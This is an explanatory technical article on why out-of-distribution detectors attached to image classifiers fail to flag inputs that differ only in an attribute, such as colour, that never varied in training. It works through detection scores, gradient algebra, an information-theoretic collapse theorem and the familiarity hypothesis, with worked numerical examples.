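# Why neural networks fail to flag inputs that differ only in an attribute, such as colour, that never varied in training

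## What it means for a network to miss a change of colour

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same source as the model's training data (in-distribution) or not (OOD). A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable weights, produces an output for any input, and high accuracy on one source of images does not guarantee accuracy on another. Engineers therefore attach a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs before anyone acts on the output. Many of these detectors can miss an input that differs from the training data in only one property if that property had the same value in every training image, even though a person would often spot the difference at once.

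Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell triangles, squares and circles apart using only grey images, and it sorts new grey shapes almost perfectly. It then receives a red triangle with the same outline and size as the grey ones. The classifier outputs "triangle" with a probability close to 1, and the detector meant to flag unfamiliar inputs does not flag it. The label is correct, but nothing indicates that this image was unlike everything in the training set. Colour here is an attribute, a property of an input that one can change while the rest stays the same. Brightness and the type of image (photograph, X-ray, microscope slide) are also attributes. An attribute with a single value throughout the training set is a constant attribute. The example is idealised, since real networks miss such changes often rather than always, and how often depends a good deal on the detector.

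### From pixels to an alarm

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. The three numbers are equal in a grey pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's results and applies a simple non-linear function to them, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results are called activations. The activations at the last layer before the class scores form a vector, which is the network's representation of the image. In a common network like ResNet-50, this vector has 2,048 numbers. A feature is a direction or single unit in the representation that responds to some property of the input, such as the number of corners.

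The final layer turns the representation into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax then converts the logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 8 for triangle, 2 for square and 1 for circle become probabilities of about 0.997, 0.002 and 0.001. During training, an algorithm adjusts all the weights a little at a time to raise the probability of the correct class on the training images, without regard to any other kind of image.

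The three probabilities always add up to 1, with no fourth option for "none of these". In *Managing the unknown*, a survey of methods for recognising unknown classes, Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023) explain that an ordinary classifier divides the whole representation space among the known classes. An unfamiliar input must therefore fall in some class's region, often far from the boundary and with high confidence. A probability of 0.997 for "triangle" means only that the triangle logit was much higher than the logits for square and circle, and adding 100 to all three would not change it.

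To get an alarm, engineers compute an OOD score, a single number for each input, and flag the input if the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Four scores come up again and again:

- The highest class probability is the simplest. The detector flags an input if even the winning class has a low probability.
- The energy score combines all the logits into one number before their conversion to probabilities, and so keeps their overall size, which the softmax throws away. Low logits across the board count as a warning.
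- Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far the representation of the new input lies from the closest representations of training images.
- Mahalanobis distance measures how far it lies from the centre of the nearest class, in units of the spread of the training data. A small departure counts for a lot in a direction where training images barely varied.

None of the four looks at the pixels. They work from the representation, or from logits that the network computes out of the representation, and if a red and a grey triangle produced exactly the same representation then no threshold on any of these scores could separate them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, press the point further. In their view a distance score answers the question whether the features are unusual, and a probability score answers the question whether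 the label is in doubt. Neither is the question whether the input came from a different source. (There are detectors that bypass the classifier and train a separate model on the images themselves, but most of the research on constant attributes concerns the kind that reads the classifier's own activations.)

### Measuring a detector

One of the two measures that recur throughout this literature is FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%. It is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. "Positive" here means "accepted as in-distribution". For example, if the threshold accepts 19 of 20 grey shapes that were not used in training, and the detector then also accepts 6 of 10 red shapes, FPR@95 is 60%. Lower is better, and a detector that assigned its scores at random would get about 95%.

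AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random out-of-distribution input has a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution one. Suppose four grey shapes (in-distribution) have anomaly scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three red shapes (out-of-distribution) have scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7. The red shape has the higher score in nine of the twelve grey–red pairs (two for the first red shape, three for the second and four for the third), so AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give red shapes lower anomaly scores than grey ones.

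*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) notes that AUROC needs no threshold, whereas FPR@95 describes performance at one setting. The two can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Suppose half of the red shapes look more anomalous than every grey shape, and each of the others looks more anomalous than 80% of the grey ones. AUROC is then 0.9, which sounds respectable. But a threshold that accepts 95% of grey shapes also accepts the less anomalous half of the red ones, so FPR@95 is 50%. FPR@95 is probably the more useful figure for someone who has to rely on the alarm.

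### Constant, irrelevant and predictive colour

It is easy to say that colour "did not matter" in training and to mean quite different things by it.

In the grey training set, colour is constant, so training gives the network no information about how a change of colour should affect the label. If triangles, squares and circles each came in every colour, colour would vary but be irrelevant to the label. Any influence of colour on the logits reduces accuracy on some images in such a training set, so training tends to remove that influence. A red triangle is in-distribution for the resulting network, and a detector is right not to flag it. If instead the triangles were mostly red, the squares mostly blue and the circles mostly green, colour would help predict the label. Training would then favour a network that uses colour, and that network could misclassify a red square as a triangle.

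Research on constant attributes often uses a single-domain training set, in which all the images share a visual context, such as a kind of microscope slide. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) defines such a set by two conditions: certain properties distinguish its context from the wider visual world, and those properties carry no information about the label within the training data. Irrelevant colour also meets the second condition, but unlike constant colour, it varies during training. Engineers can turn a constant colour into an irrelevant one without collecting new images, and many training procedures do this by randomly recolouring the images they use.

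Training only on grey images does not by itself make a network insensitive to colour. A unit in the first layer might compute a weighted sum of a pixel's red, green and blue values. For a grey pixel whose three values are all 0.6, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.6. Weights of 0.9, −0.4 and 0.5 also give 0.6, because both sets add up to 1 and only the total matters for grey pixels. For a pure red pixel (1, 0, 0), however, the first set gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.9. Two networks can therefore produce the same outputs for every grey image but different outputs for red ones. If a detector fails to flag a coloured input, the explanation must lie either in how training shapes the weights or in how the detector uses the network's output.

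### A new look or a new class

The red triangle is still a triangle, and researchers call a change that leaves the label intact a covariate shift. The distribution of inputs changes, P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), but the relation between input and label does not, P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x). Li and colleagues give the examples of moving from handwritten to typed characters and from natural images to cartoons. A semantic shift introduces a new class, as when the grey classifier receives a hexagon, which fits none of its three labels. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, treat the two shifts as separate axes, so an image can differ from the training data along either or both.

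Networks miss new colours for the same reason they miss new classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance would detect dogs. It reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The representations of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, which is not surprising, because telling a cat from an aeroplane or a truck does not require the features that tell it from a dog. A colour that never varied in training is a purer case of the same problem. Dogs differ from cats in many ways, some of which might happen to affect the representation, while the red triangle differs from the grey one only in colour.

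The grey classifier did not flag the red triangle, but this is arguably not a failure. *OpenOOD v1.5* describes an ideal system as one that is robust to covariate shift and detects semantic shift. By that standard the classifier did well, because the change in colour was harmless and it still got the label right.

A training set with no red triangles cannot show whether the change of colour is harmless, because whether a red triangle counts as a triangle depends on how people use the label. Colour sometimes does change the correct label. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barney, a purple cartoon character, whom a network might classify as a dinosaur because purple played no part in what it learned about dinosaurs. A change that does not affect the correct label can still make the network less accurate. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution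 Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested skin-lesion classifiers on images with ink marks, which the training images lacked, and accuracy fell by 20 percentage points for purple ink. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the tension between tolerating a shift and reporting it, and propose a measure that takes account of both. A user may well want both a correct label and a report that something has changed, but for the red triangle the network gives only the label.

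### When a pathology classifier receives a chest X-ray

Outside the toy example, an input that changes a constant attribute often also belongs to a new class. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues describe a hospital system that classifies pathology slides and receives a chest X-ray because somebody mislabelled the data. Every image in its training set was a slide, so the type of image was constant. None of its labels fits an X-ray, but the softmax still assigns them probabilities that sum to 1. If nothing flags the input, the system will give the X-ray a tissue label, possibly with high confidence.

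They tested this combination, though they did not report an actual incident of this kind. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large and varied collection of photographs, trained it further on slides of colon tissue, and measured what share of chest X-rays various detectors accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of genuine slides. ReAct, a method that caps unusually large activations before computing the logits, accepted 41.0% of the X-rays. Mahalanobis distance accepted 16.7%, nearest-neighbour distance 12.4%, the highest class probability 3.3%, and the energy score 3.1%.

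The paper's discussion leads with the 41%, the worst result of the group. The plain energy score did well enough on X-rays, but on the same network it accepted 89.1% of the everyday photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, against 8.7% for Mahalanobis distance. A hospital that had chosen its detector by testing it on X-rays would have chosen badly for everyday photographs, and it cannot know beforehand which kinds of image it will receive. The spread between scores also suggests that at least some of what distinguishes an X-ray from a slide must have reached the activations, since all these detectors worked from one trained network.

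Explanations differ on how much information about a colour change reaches the network's features, and in what form. Yang and colleagues argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that training never builds a feature for a constant attribute, or removes one that already existed, because such a feature does not help predict the label. A rival explanation is that the information survives in the representation but has little or no effect on the OOD score. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) gives this some support by measuring a gap between what a classifier trained with OOD examples can read out of the features and what a detector without those examples picks up. It is also possible that networks store a quantity such as brightness or redness as a few coarse ranges, with different units for each, instead of as a value that grows with the quantity. An extreme new value would then fall into an existing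 range and produce activations much like the familiar ones.

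## The view that training never built a feature for the attribute

When every training image is grey, a unit that responds to redness doesn't improve any predictions, so training may never produce one. A red triangle and a grey one would then have the same representation. Simple algebra shows how far this is true for a network's first layer.

### What grey images can change in the first layer

Suppose a unit computes u = aR + bG + cB from the red, green and blue values of one pixel. (A real first-layer unit combines a small patch of pixels, but the same argument applies at each position in the patch.) Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, L, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes how fast L changes with each weight (the weight's gradient) and moves every weight a small step in the direction that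 lowers L. By the chain rule, the gradient is R·∂L/∂u for a, G·∂L/∂u for b and B·∂L/∂u for c. In a grey pixel R, G and B are equal, so the gradients are equal and each step changes a, b and c by the same amount. This can change their sum but not the differences a − b and b − c.

The unit's response to colour depends entirely on those differences. If training on grey images raises each of the weights from the earlier example (0.9, −0.4 and 0.5) by 0.1, the output for a grey pixel of brightness 0.6 rises from 0.6 to 0.78, and the output for a pure red pixel rises from 0.9 to 1.0. The red weight exceeds the green one by 1.3 both before and after. That gap comes from the random initial weights, and the gradient from a grey image cannot change it.

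This depends on R, G and B still being equal when they reach the network. Many image pipelines subtract a separate average from each colour channel and divide by a separate spread, after which a grey pixel usually has three unequal values. The gradients can then move the weights in two independent directions instead of one, but the third direction still gets no gradient. When the channels are equal, the argument also holds for Adam, another common training algorithm, because Adam rescales each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients, so three weights with identical gradients get identical steps.

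Most training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the update for a weight w with gradient g is

w ← w − η(g + λw).

The weights a and b receive the same gradient, so it cancels in their difference d = a − b, which follows the rule d ← (1 − ηλ)d. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 0.0005, each step multiplies d by 0.99995. After 100,000 steps, about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the difference remains, so a gap of 1.3 shrinks to about 0.009. Without weight decay, the gap would stay at 1.3. Weight decay also shrinks the sum of the weights, but the network relies on that sum to tell shapes apart, so the gradients keep restoring it.

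Suppose weight decay has run long enough to make the weights a, b and c equal. The unit then responds only to the average of R, G and B, which is one third for both a pure red pixel (1, 0, 0) and a grey pixel (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If this holds for every unit in the first layer, a red triangle and a dark grey one produce identical activations in that layer and all later ones. This is the best case for the view that the feature is missing, and it requires only grey training images, weight decay and enough training time.

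In practice, training is often too short for decay to remove weight differences. For the ResNet-50 experiments in *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate and decay as in the calculation above. They added momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each step into the following ones and in effect makes steps ten times as long. They also lowered the learning rate gradually towards zero, which halves its average. Together, these changes make decay about five times as fast per step. But one of their datasets has only 2,786 butterfly photographs. At 256 images per step and 300 passes through the data, training lasts at most 3,300 steps, and a weight difference that received no gradient would keep at least 44% of its starting size.

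The difference would not be random, either, because pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of colour photographs, had probably given the first layer useful colour detectors. The view that training never built the feature therefore cannot be right for a network like this. For the feature to be missing, further training would have to remove it, and weight decay alone looks too slow to do that on a small dataset.

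### A constant attribute as a second bias

Grey images give no gradient to weights on the differences between colour channels, because those differences are zero. Many other constant attributes are nonzero, such as a pink stain on every microscope slide or a white border around every photograph, and training affects them differently.

A bias is a number that a unit adds to its output whatever the input is. Suppose that a class's logit includes the terms wx + b, where b is the bias and x is an input that equals 1 in every training image. The gradient for w is x times the gradient for b, so the two gradients are identical when x is 1. If w and b both start at zero, and the training images require the logit to be 2 lower overall, w and b each end up at −1. For an image with x = 0, these terms contribute −1 instead of −2, so the logit is 1 higher. The network therefore responds to the change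 in x, even though no training image required it to distinguish x = 1 from x = 0.

How strongly it responds depends on the scale of the input. If x has the constant value v, then w ends up at v times b, and setting x to zero moves the logit by 2v²/(1 + v²). That is 1 for v = 1, 1.8 for v = 3 and about 0.02 for v = 0.1. Weight decay does not necessarily remove this response. It penalises the sum of squares, which for v = 1 is smallest when −2 is split evenly between w and b (2, compared with 4 if w is 0 and b is −2). Some recipes apply decay to w but not to b, and then the offset slowly moves into b and the response fades.

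A network can therefore respond to colour even if training provided no gradient for detecting it, but that response may not mark the input as unusual. In the example the logit went up. Under the energy score, high logits indicate familiarity, so the changed image may look more ordinary than the training images did. If the class had required an offset of +2 instead, removing x would have lowered the logit by 1 and made the image look slightly suspicious. The sign of the change depends on the offset that the class required during training, not on novelty.

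By the same reasoning, all-red and all-grey training sets have different effects. In an all-red set, G and B are zero everywhere, so the network learns only the red weight, while the green and blue weights keep their random starting values or decay. A grey test image then activates two inputs that were zero throughout training. With red, green and blue weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the unit's output is 0.3 for a red pixel of strength 0.6 and 0.6 for a grey pixel of the same strength. Once the green and blue weights have decayed to zero, the two outputs are equal. A detector that misses the change from grey to red might therefore catch the change from red to grey, or vice versa.

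### The domain feature collapse theorem

Yang and colleagues use information theory to extend the argument from single units to whole representations. The entropy H of a quantity is the uncertainty about its value, measured in bits. Three equally common shapes have an entropy of log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. The mutual information I between two quantities is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

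Their theorem divides an image x into class features x_y, which determine the label, and domain features x_d, which determine what kind of image it is, and assumes that the two are independent. The network turns x into a representation z. Such a representation is sufficient if I(x;y|z) = 0, which means that someone who knows z could learn nothing more about the label y by looking at the image. It is minimal if one can compute it from any other sufficient representation, so that it holds nothing superfluous. Training, in this account, minimises

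I(x;z) − β·I(z;y).

The I(x;z) term penalises all information that the representation retains about the image, the I(z;y) term favours information about the label, and β sets the balance between them. By the theorem, any sufficient representation that minimises this loss has I(x_d;z) = 0, which means it contains no information about the domain features.

In the proof, the network computes z from x without randomness, so I(x;z) equals H(z). All sufficient representations contain the same amount of information about the label, so only H(z) distinguishes them. A representation that depends only on the domain features cannot predict the label, while one that depends on both class and domain features can, but needs extra bits for the domain features. The smallest sufficient representation therefore depends only on the class features.

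Suppose that half the training shapes are red and half are grey, independently of shape. A representation that records only the shape contains 1.58 bits, and one that also records the colour contains 2.58 bits. Both predict the label perfectly, so the loss is one bit lower without the colour. For example, whether the label "dinosaur" fits Barney, the purple cartoon character, depends on x_y and x_d together, but x_y is enough to predict the label on the training images.

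If the calculation is repeated with only grey shapes, the two representations have the same loss, because a colour that never varies has an entropy of zero and recording it adds nothing to the 1.58 bits. Minimising the loss then gives no reason to prefer the representation without colour. The proof in the paper's appendix excludes this case because it considers only variables with an entropy above zero. It does apply to domain features that vary while the domain itself stays fixed, such as the shade of a stain that differs a little from slide to slide.

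The conclusion still holds for a strictly constant attribute, but for a trivial reason. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so if H(x_d) is zero, I(x_d;z) is zero for every representation z. This is true even of a representation that copies every pixel, which would preserve the difference between a red triangle and a grey one. We therefore cannot infer from zero mutual information on the training images whether a detector could notice a change of colour.

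The relevant quantity is the mutual information at deployment, when colour does vary. If half of the incoming shapes are red, colour has an entropy of one bit, and a representation may retain all, part or none of it. A network whose colour weights are all equal may retain nothing about the colour, provided that brightness does not reveal it, while one whose weights have the same sums but still have their random differences may retain the whole bit. Both networks produce identical outputs for every grey image, so neither ordinary training nor the theorem's loss can favour one over the other on the basis of those outputs.

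Mutual information also doesn't depend on the size of a difference in activation. A difference that has shrunk to 0.7% of its original value can still carry the full bit, as long as rounding or other variation doesn't obscure it. So weight decay can make a response to colour too small for a given detector to pick up long before it destroys the information.

The theorem also doesn't fully match actual training. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class, which doesn't penalise the representation for retaining information. Yang and colleagues concede that real training may not produce a minimal representation, such as when the network has far more weights than it needs or when regularisation (weight decay and similar measures) is weak. They make the weaker claim that some compression always takes place. That is plausible, but the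 network could compress an image by discarding fine texture and still keep its colour.

The paper uses Fano's inequality, which relates mutual information to the lowest possible error rate, to cover partial compression. For two equally common kinds of image, the inequality is H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I, where e is the error rate, I is the information in bits that the representation retains about the kind of image, and H_b(e) = −e·log₂e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e). If the representation retains 0.1 bits, even the best possible detector is wrong at least 31.6% of the time. The inequality is only meaningful for data that contains both kinds of image, so I has to be measured at deployment, and the theorem does not establish that it is low there.

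The inequality also works in only one direction. Little information guarantees poor detection, but a detector with plentiful information can still perform poorly if it uses that information badly. The paper acknowledges this, and that its benchmark results do not measure I(x_d;z) directly.

A theorem about the lowest point of a loss also leaves open which solution training will reach. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, trained a network to reproduce the representations that CLIP, a network pretrained on a very broad collection of captioned images, gave to the training images. The new network had the same design as CLIP but started from random weights. With a simple classifier on top, it was about as accurate as CLIP on new images like those in training, but on five altered versions of ImageNet it closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks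 and CLIP. Even a loss that specified the entire representation for every training image did not determine how the network would represent other images, and a loss that specifies only the label presumably determines even less.

### Familiar features and new ones

Both the idea that classifiers discard information they do not need and the observation that they keep some of it predate the theorem. *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, 2021) describes a project to monitor the health of streams by photographing and classifying freshwater insects. The software could tell 54 classes apart with about 90% accuracy, but there are roughly 76,000 species of freshwater insect, and samples also contain leaves, small stones and rubbish. In 2011, when the threshold was set so that false alarms and missed novelties were equally frequent, both rates were about 20%, which made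 the classifier unusable on its own.

One simple way to detect unfamiliar images is to flag any image whose highest logit is low. This worked fairly well, although Dietterich argued that it should not, since a classifier ought to discard everything in an image that is irrelevant to its classes. To find out how much useful information remained, he and his colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and used the other four as anomalies. The highest logit gave an AUROC of 0.776. They then trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to separate familiar from unfamiliar classes using the network's representation and labelled examples of both, and it reached 0.905. When the network itself had also been trained on all ten classes, the forest reached 0.987.

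The rise from 0.905 to 0.987 gives some support to the view that features are missing, because the six-class network had not learned everything that would have helped. But the larger rise, from 0.776 to 0.905, came from information already in the representation. In CIFAR-100, with 80 familiar and 20 unfamiliar classes, the three figures were 0.717, 0.789 and 0.809, so missing features accounted for an even smaller share of the shortfall. However, all of these anomalies were new classes, not familiar objects in a new colour.

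Dietterich wrote in his slides that "we have no theory why" so much survives training. He guessed that in a network with many more weights than it needs, the gradients shrink towards zero as the network fits its training images, so training may stop before it has removed what the labels do not require. This agrees with the algebra for grey images, where only weight decay acts on the colour differences.

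He and his colleague Alex Guyer later proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) describes as the basis of most work on detecting anomalies with deep networks. The hypothesis is that a detector based on the highest logit succeeds mainly because familiar features are absent from an unfamiliar image, and only to a small extent because new features are present. A logit is a weighted sum of activations. An unfamiliar object tends to activate fewer of the features that count in favour of any known class, so even the highest logit is low.

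Guyer and Dietterich counted activations in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. On average, images from those classes activated about ten features above a threshold of 1, and images from the other four classes activated about six. They then trained another network on eight kinds of object and blurred the objects in test photographs to find out which features depended on them. For each of 857 photographs of unfamiliar objects, they identified the features that had lowered the logit. In the photograph with the lowest logit, features that normally respond to the object and support the class accounted for a drop of 6.2. Features that respond to the object and count against the class, a possible sign of something new, accounted for only 0.13. Across all the photographs, the supporting features explained nearly all the variation in the logit.

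The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a familiar object should cause false alarms, and blurring the familiar objects did reduce AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. It further predicts that training on additional classes should help, because the network then learns more features whose absence a detector can detect. Adding 80 classes to a network that had to recognise ten raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, and unfamiliar images still activated fewer features than familiar ones.

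Another prediction was that the highest logit would do better than Mahalanobis distance, which gives weight to features whether or not they matter to the class in question. On CIFAR-10, the highest logit scored 0.883 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.597. This advantage does not extend to changes in the type of image. On the colon-slide network, Mahalanobis distance missed far fewer everyday photographs than the energy score did. Those photographs must have moved the representation in directions that the training slides hardly used, which is more like adding a new feature than removing a familiar one.

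The hypothesis predicts that a detector will miss a recoloured object if its other familiar features are intact. If the features for corners and sides respond to a red triangle as they do to a grey one, the logit for "triangle" is just as high and nothing familiar is missing. The colour is new, but no feature for it contributes to the score. However, a colour change can also interfere with shape. If the first layer weights the colour channels equally, a pure red triangle on a grey background of brightness one third would be invisible to it, because both have the same channel average. The corners and sides would vanish from the activations, the logits would probably fall, and the detector might well flag the image. On a white background, the same triangle would pass as dark grey. The outcome would therefore depend on brightness, although a person would say that the colour had changed in both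 cases.

Guyer and Dietterich also compared deep networks with animals. Kittens raised among only vertical lines were almost blind to horizontal ones, and deep networks may likewise detect only the kinds of variation that occurred during training. Line orientation was constant for those kittens, much as colour is for the grey classifier.

If the representation really lacks the new feature, a detector needs another source of information. Sivaprasad and Fritz use the input image. Their detector is built on a B-cos network, whose whole calculation for any given image reduces to a single set of weights on that image's pixels. Their novelty score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between those weights and the image, so it is high when much of the image plays no part in the calculation. They add this to a familiarity score, the distance from the image's representation to its two nearest neighbours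 among the normal training images.

Comparing a unit's weights with its input could help because it can distinguish red from a dark grey that produces the same output. If the unit weights red, green and blue equally, its weight vector points in the direction (1, 1, 1). A grey pixel lies in exactly that direction, so its novelty score is 0. For a pure red pixel, the cosine between the weights and the input is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the score is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42.

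Sivaprasad and Fritz report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult benchmarks. The changes in AUROC are smaller. Compared with the earlier method that had the best average over eight datasets, they range from a loss of 0.3 percentage points on images of cars to a gain of 2.9 on MVTec, a collection of photographs of manufactured items with defects. The arithmetic above is a reason to expect the method to work on a change of colour, but none of the eight datasets isolates such a change, so these results don't test that expectation.

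### Networks also learn features they do not need

Zhang and colleagues show that, in an important class of networks, a network learns features unrelated to the label while it learns features that predict it. They call this effect feature contamination. It contradicts the argument's assumption so far that training leaves alone whatever does not help to predict the label.

Their mathematical model has two classes and two kinds of feature. Core features determine the class, while background features vary independently of it. The network has one hidden layer of units with the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. During training, each of many hidden units comes to be active mostly for one class, its positive class, and mostly inactive for the other. An inactive unit passes on no gradient. The push on the unit's weight for a background feature is then proportional to the average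 of

(+1 for the positive class, −1 for the other) × (1 if the unit is active, 0 if not) × z,

where z is the strength of the background feature in the image.

Suppose the classes are equally common, z averages 0.5 in both, and a unit is active for 90% of its positive class and 10% of the other. The positive class contributes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the other class contributes −0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.025. The total is 0.2, so the weight for the background feature grows, even though the feature carries no information about the class. In a linear network, which has no ReLU, every unit passes on a gradient for every image, so the contributions are 0.25 and −0.25, which cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove both results, and also that the ReLU network makes serious errors when the background features change sign at test time, despite being almost perfect on images like those in training.

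This result contradicts the general claim that training discards whatever is irrelevant to the label. It also counts against reading the collapse theorem as a description of ordinary networks, since the model included weight decay and the effect still occurred. It is less clear whether the result extends to an attribute that never varies, because the model requires every background feature to have nonzero variance. The proof, like that of the collapse theorem, therefore doesn't cover strictly constant attributes.

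The formula for the push on the weight still suggests an answer, because it depends on the average of z, not on whether z varies. If z is 0.5 in every image, the total is again 0.2, and if z is 0 in every image, the total is 0. A constant attribute should therefore contaminate the hidden units only if its value is non-zero. This matches the earlier result about biases, for a related reason. The model's hidden units have no biases, so a constant input can substitute for one. In a network with biases, the biases and the constant input would each supply part of the offset.

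Feature contamination changes nothing for the grey triangles, because the differences between colour channels are zero in every training image and no gradient builds a detector for them. It could matter a lot for microscope slides with a pink stain, because the stain has a non-zero value in every image and many units would come to include it.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the effect in deeper networks. They added red padding, unrelated to the labels, to the images in CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet on them. When visualised, the network's features differed clearly in colour from those of a network trained on the original images. This comparison was visual and did not measure whether a detector would flag images without the red padding.

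In the model, contamination would make some changes easier to detect. If a unit receives 1.0 from core features and 0.5 from the constant stain, removing the stain lowers its input from 1.5 to 1.0, which reduces its activation and any logit that depends on it. A detector based on the highest logit would register the loss of a familiar feature and might flag the slide. Doubling the stain's strength would instead raise the input to 2.0, and the detector would score the slide as more familiar than any in the training set.

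## The view that the information survives and the score does not read it

Weight decay is slow, so a red triangle may well activate a trained network differently from a grey one. A detector can still miss the difference because an OOD score reduces 2,048 activations to one number. Some formulas ignore or play down certain directions in the representation, and in others a small shift has little effect because training images differ from each other by much more. If either applies to the shift from grey to red, the score hardly changes even though the information is present.

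Changing the score alone can make a large difference. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) used a general-purpose image network with frozen weights to represent cells cropped from microscope slides, then tried to detect crops from slides produced by other scanners. The highest class probability from a simple classifier on top of the network reached an AUROC of 0.467, slightly worse than chance, while Mahalanobis distance on the same frozen features reached 0.926. The activations therefore contained clear information about the change of scanner that the class probabilities didn't reflect.

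### Three scores as formulas

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed the energy score. For an image x with logits f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, one for each class, the energy is

E(x) = −T · log[exp(f₁(x)/T) + exp(f₂(x)/T) + …],

where T is a constant, usually 1. A high energy counts as a warning. For the logits 8, 2 and 1 the energy is −8.003. Subtracting 5 from each logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged but raises the energy to −3.003, so the image looks more suspicious.

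The nearest-neighbour score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) doesn't use the logits. It divides every representation by its own length, so that only its direction matters, and then measures the ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the new image to its k-th nearest training image:

S(z) = ‖z/‖z‖ − z₍ₖ₎‖.

Here z is the representation of the new image, z₍ₖ₎ is that neighbour's representation after the same division, and ‖·‖ means length. Euclidean distance weights all directions equally.

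Mahalanobis distance doesn't. With μ_c for the centre of class c and V for the covariance matrix, which records how the training representations vary, its square is

M_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ(V + rI)⁻¹(z − μ_c).

The detector uses the smallest value over all classes. The formula is easier to read along the directions in which the training data vary independently of each other. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write it in this form without r. With r, it becomes

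M_c(z) = a₁²/(v₁ + r) + a₂²/(v₂ + r) + …,

where a₁ is how far the image lies from the class centre in the first direction and v₁ is the variance of the training data in that direction.

The constant r is a regulariser. Without it, a direction with no variance would cause a division by zero, and a direction whose variance is estimated from too few images would get an unreliable weight. According to *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026), r = 0 gives the standard Mahalanobis distance, and a very large r gives something proportional to Euclidean distance.

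The choice of r matters most for a constant attribute. In a network trained on grey shapes, a direction that responds only to colour has zero variance, so a shift of size a in that direction adds a²/r to the score. A shift of 0.01 adds 10 if r is 0.00001, but only 0.0001 if r is 1.

### The same shift under different scores

Suppose the representation has only two directions. One separates the classes and has a variance of 100. The other responds to colour and has a variance of 0.01, perhaps because the camera's colour balance drifts a little. For simplicity, let all distances be measured from the centre of the whole training set.

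| Shift | Added to squared Euclidean distance | Added to squared Mahalanobis distance | The same, with r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in the colour direction | 0.09 | 9 | about 0.09 |
| 5 in the class direction | 25 | 0.25 | about 0.25 |

A typical grey shape lies about 10 from the centre in the class direction, so its squared Euclidean distance is around 100. A shift of 0.3 in the colour direction adds only 0.09 to that, which is too little to notice. But the standard deviation in the colour direction is only 0.1, so the same shift is three standard deviations and adds 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. This stands out because grey shapes average only 2 (1 for each direction). Adding 1 to each variance hides the shift again, because it then adds only 0.09/1.01, or about 0.09.

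The second row shows the opposite weakness, which is that a large shift in a direction that already varied a lot adds almost nothing to Mahalanobis distance. If a new colour moves the representation along such a direction, dividing by the variance makes it harder to detect. Anthony and colleagues found that the colour of image artefacts does lie along high-variance directions.

A shift of three standard deviations in one direction adds 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is much harder to detect in a representation with 2,048 directions than in one with two. If all 2,048 directions varied independently with a normal distribution, the squared distance of a familiar image would average 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64, so an extra 9 would go unnoticed. For the score to flag the image, the colour would have to move the representation further, or in many directions at once.

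Nearest-neighbour distance does better in the two-direction example than the Euclidean column suggests, because it depends on the gaps between training images, not their overall spread. With 10,000 training images and no division by length, a grey shape near the centre typically has a neighbour about 0.01 away, while the shifted image's nearest neighbour is about 0.1 away. This advantage shrinks as the number of class directions grows, because the training images lie further apart.

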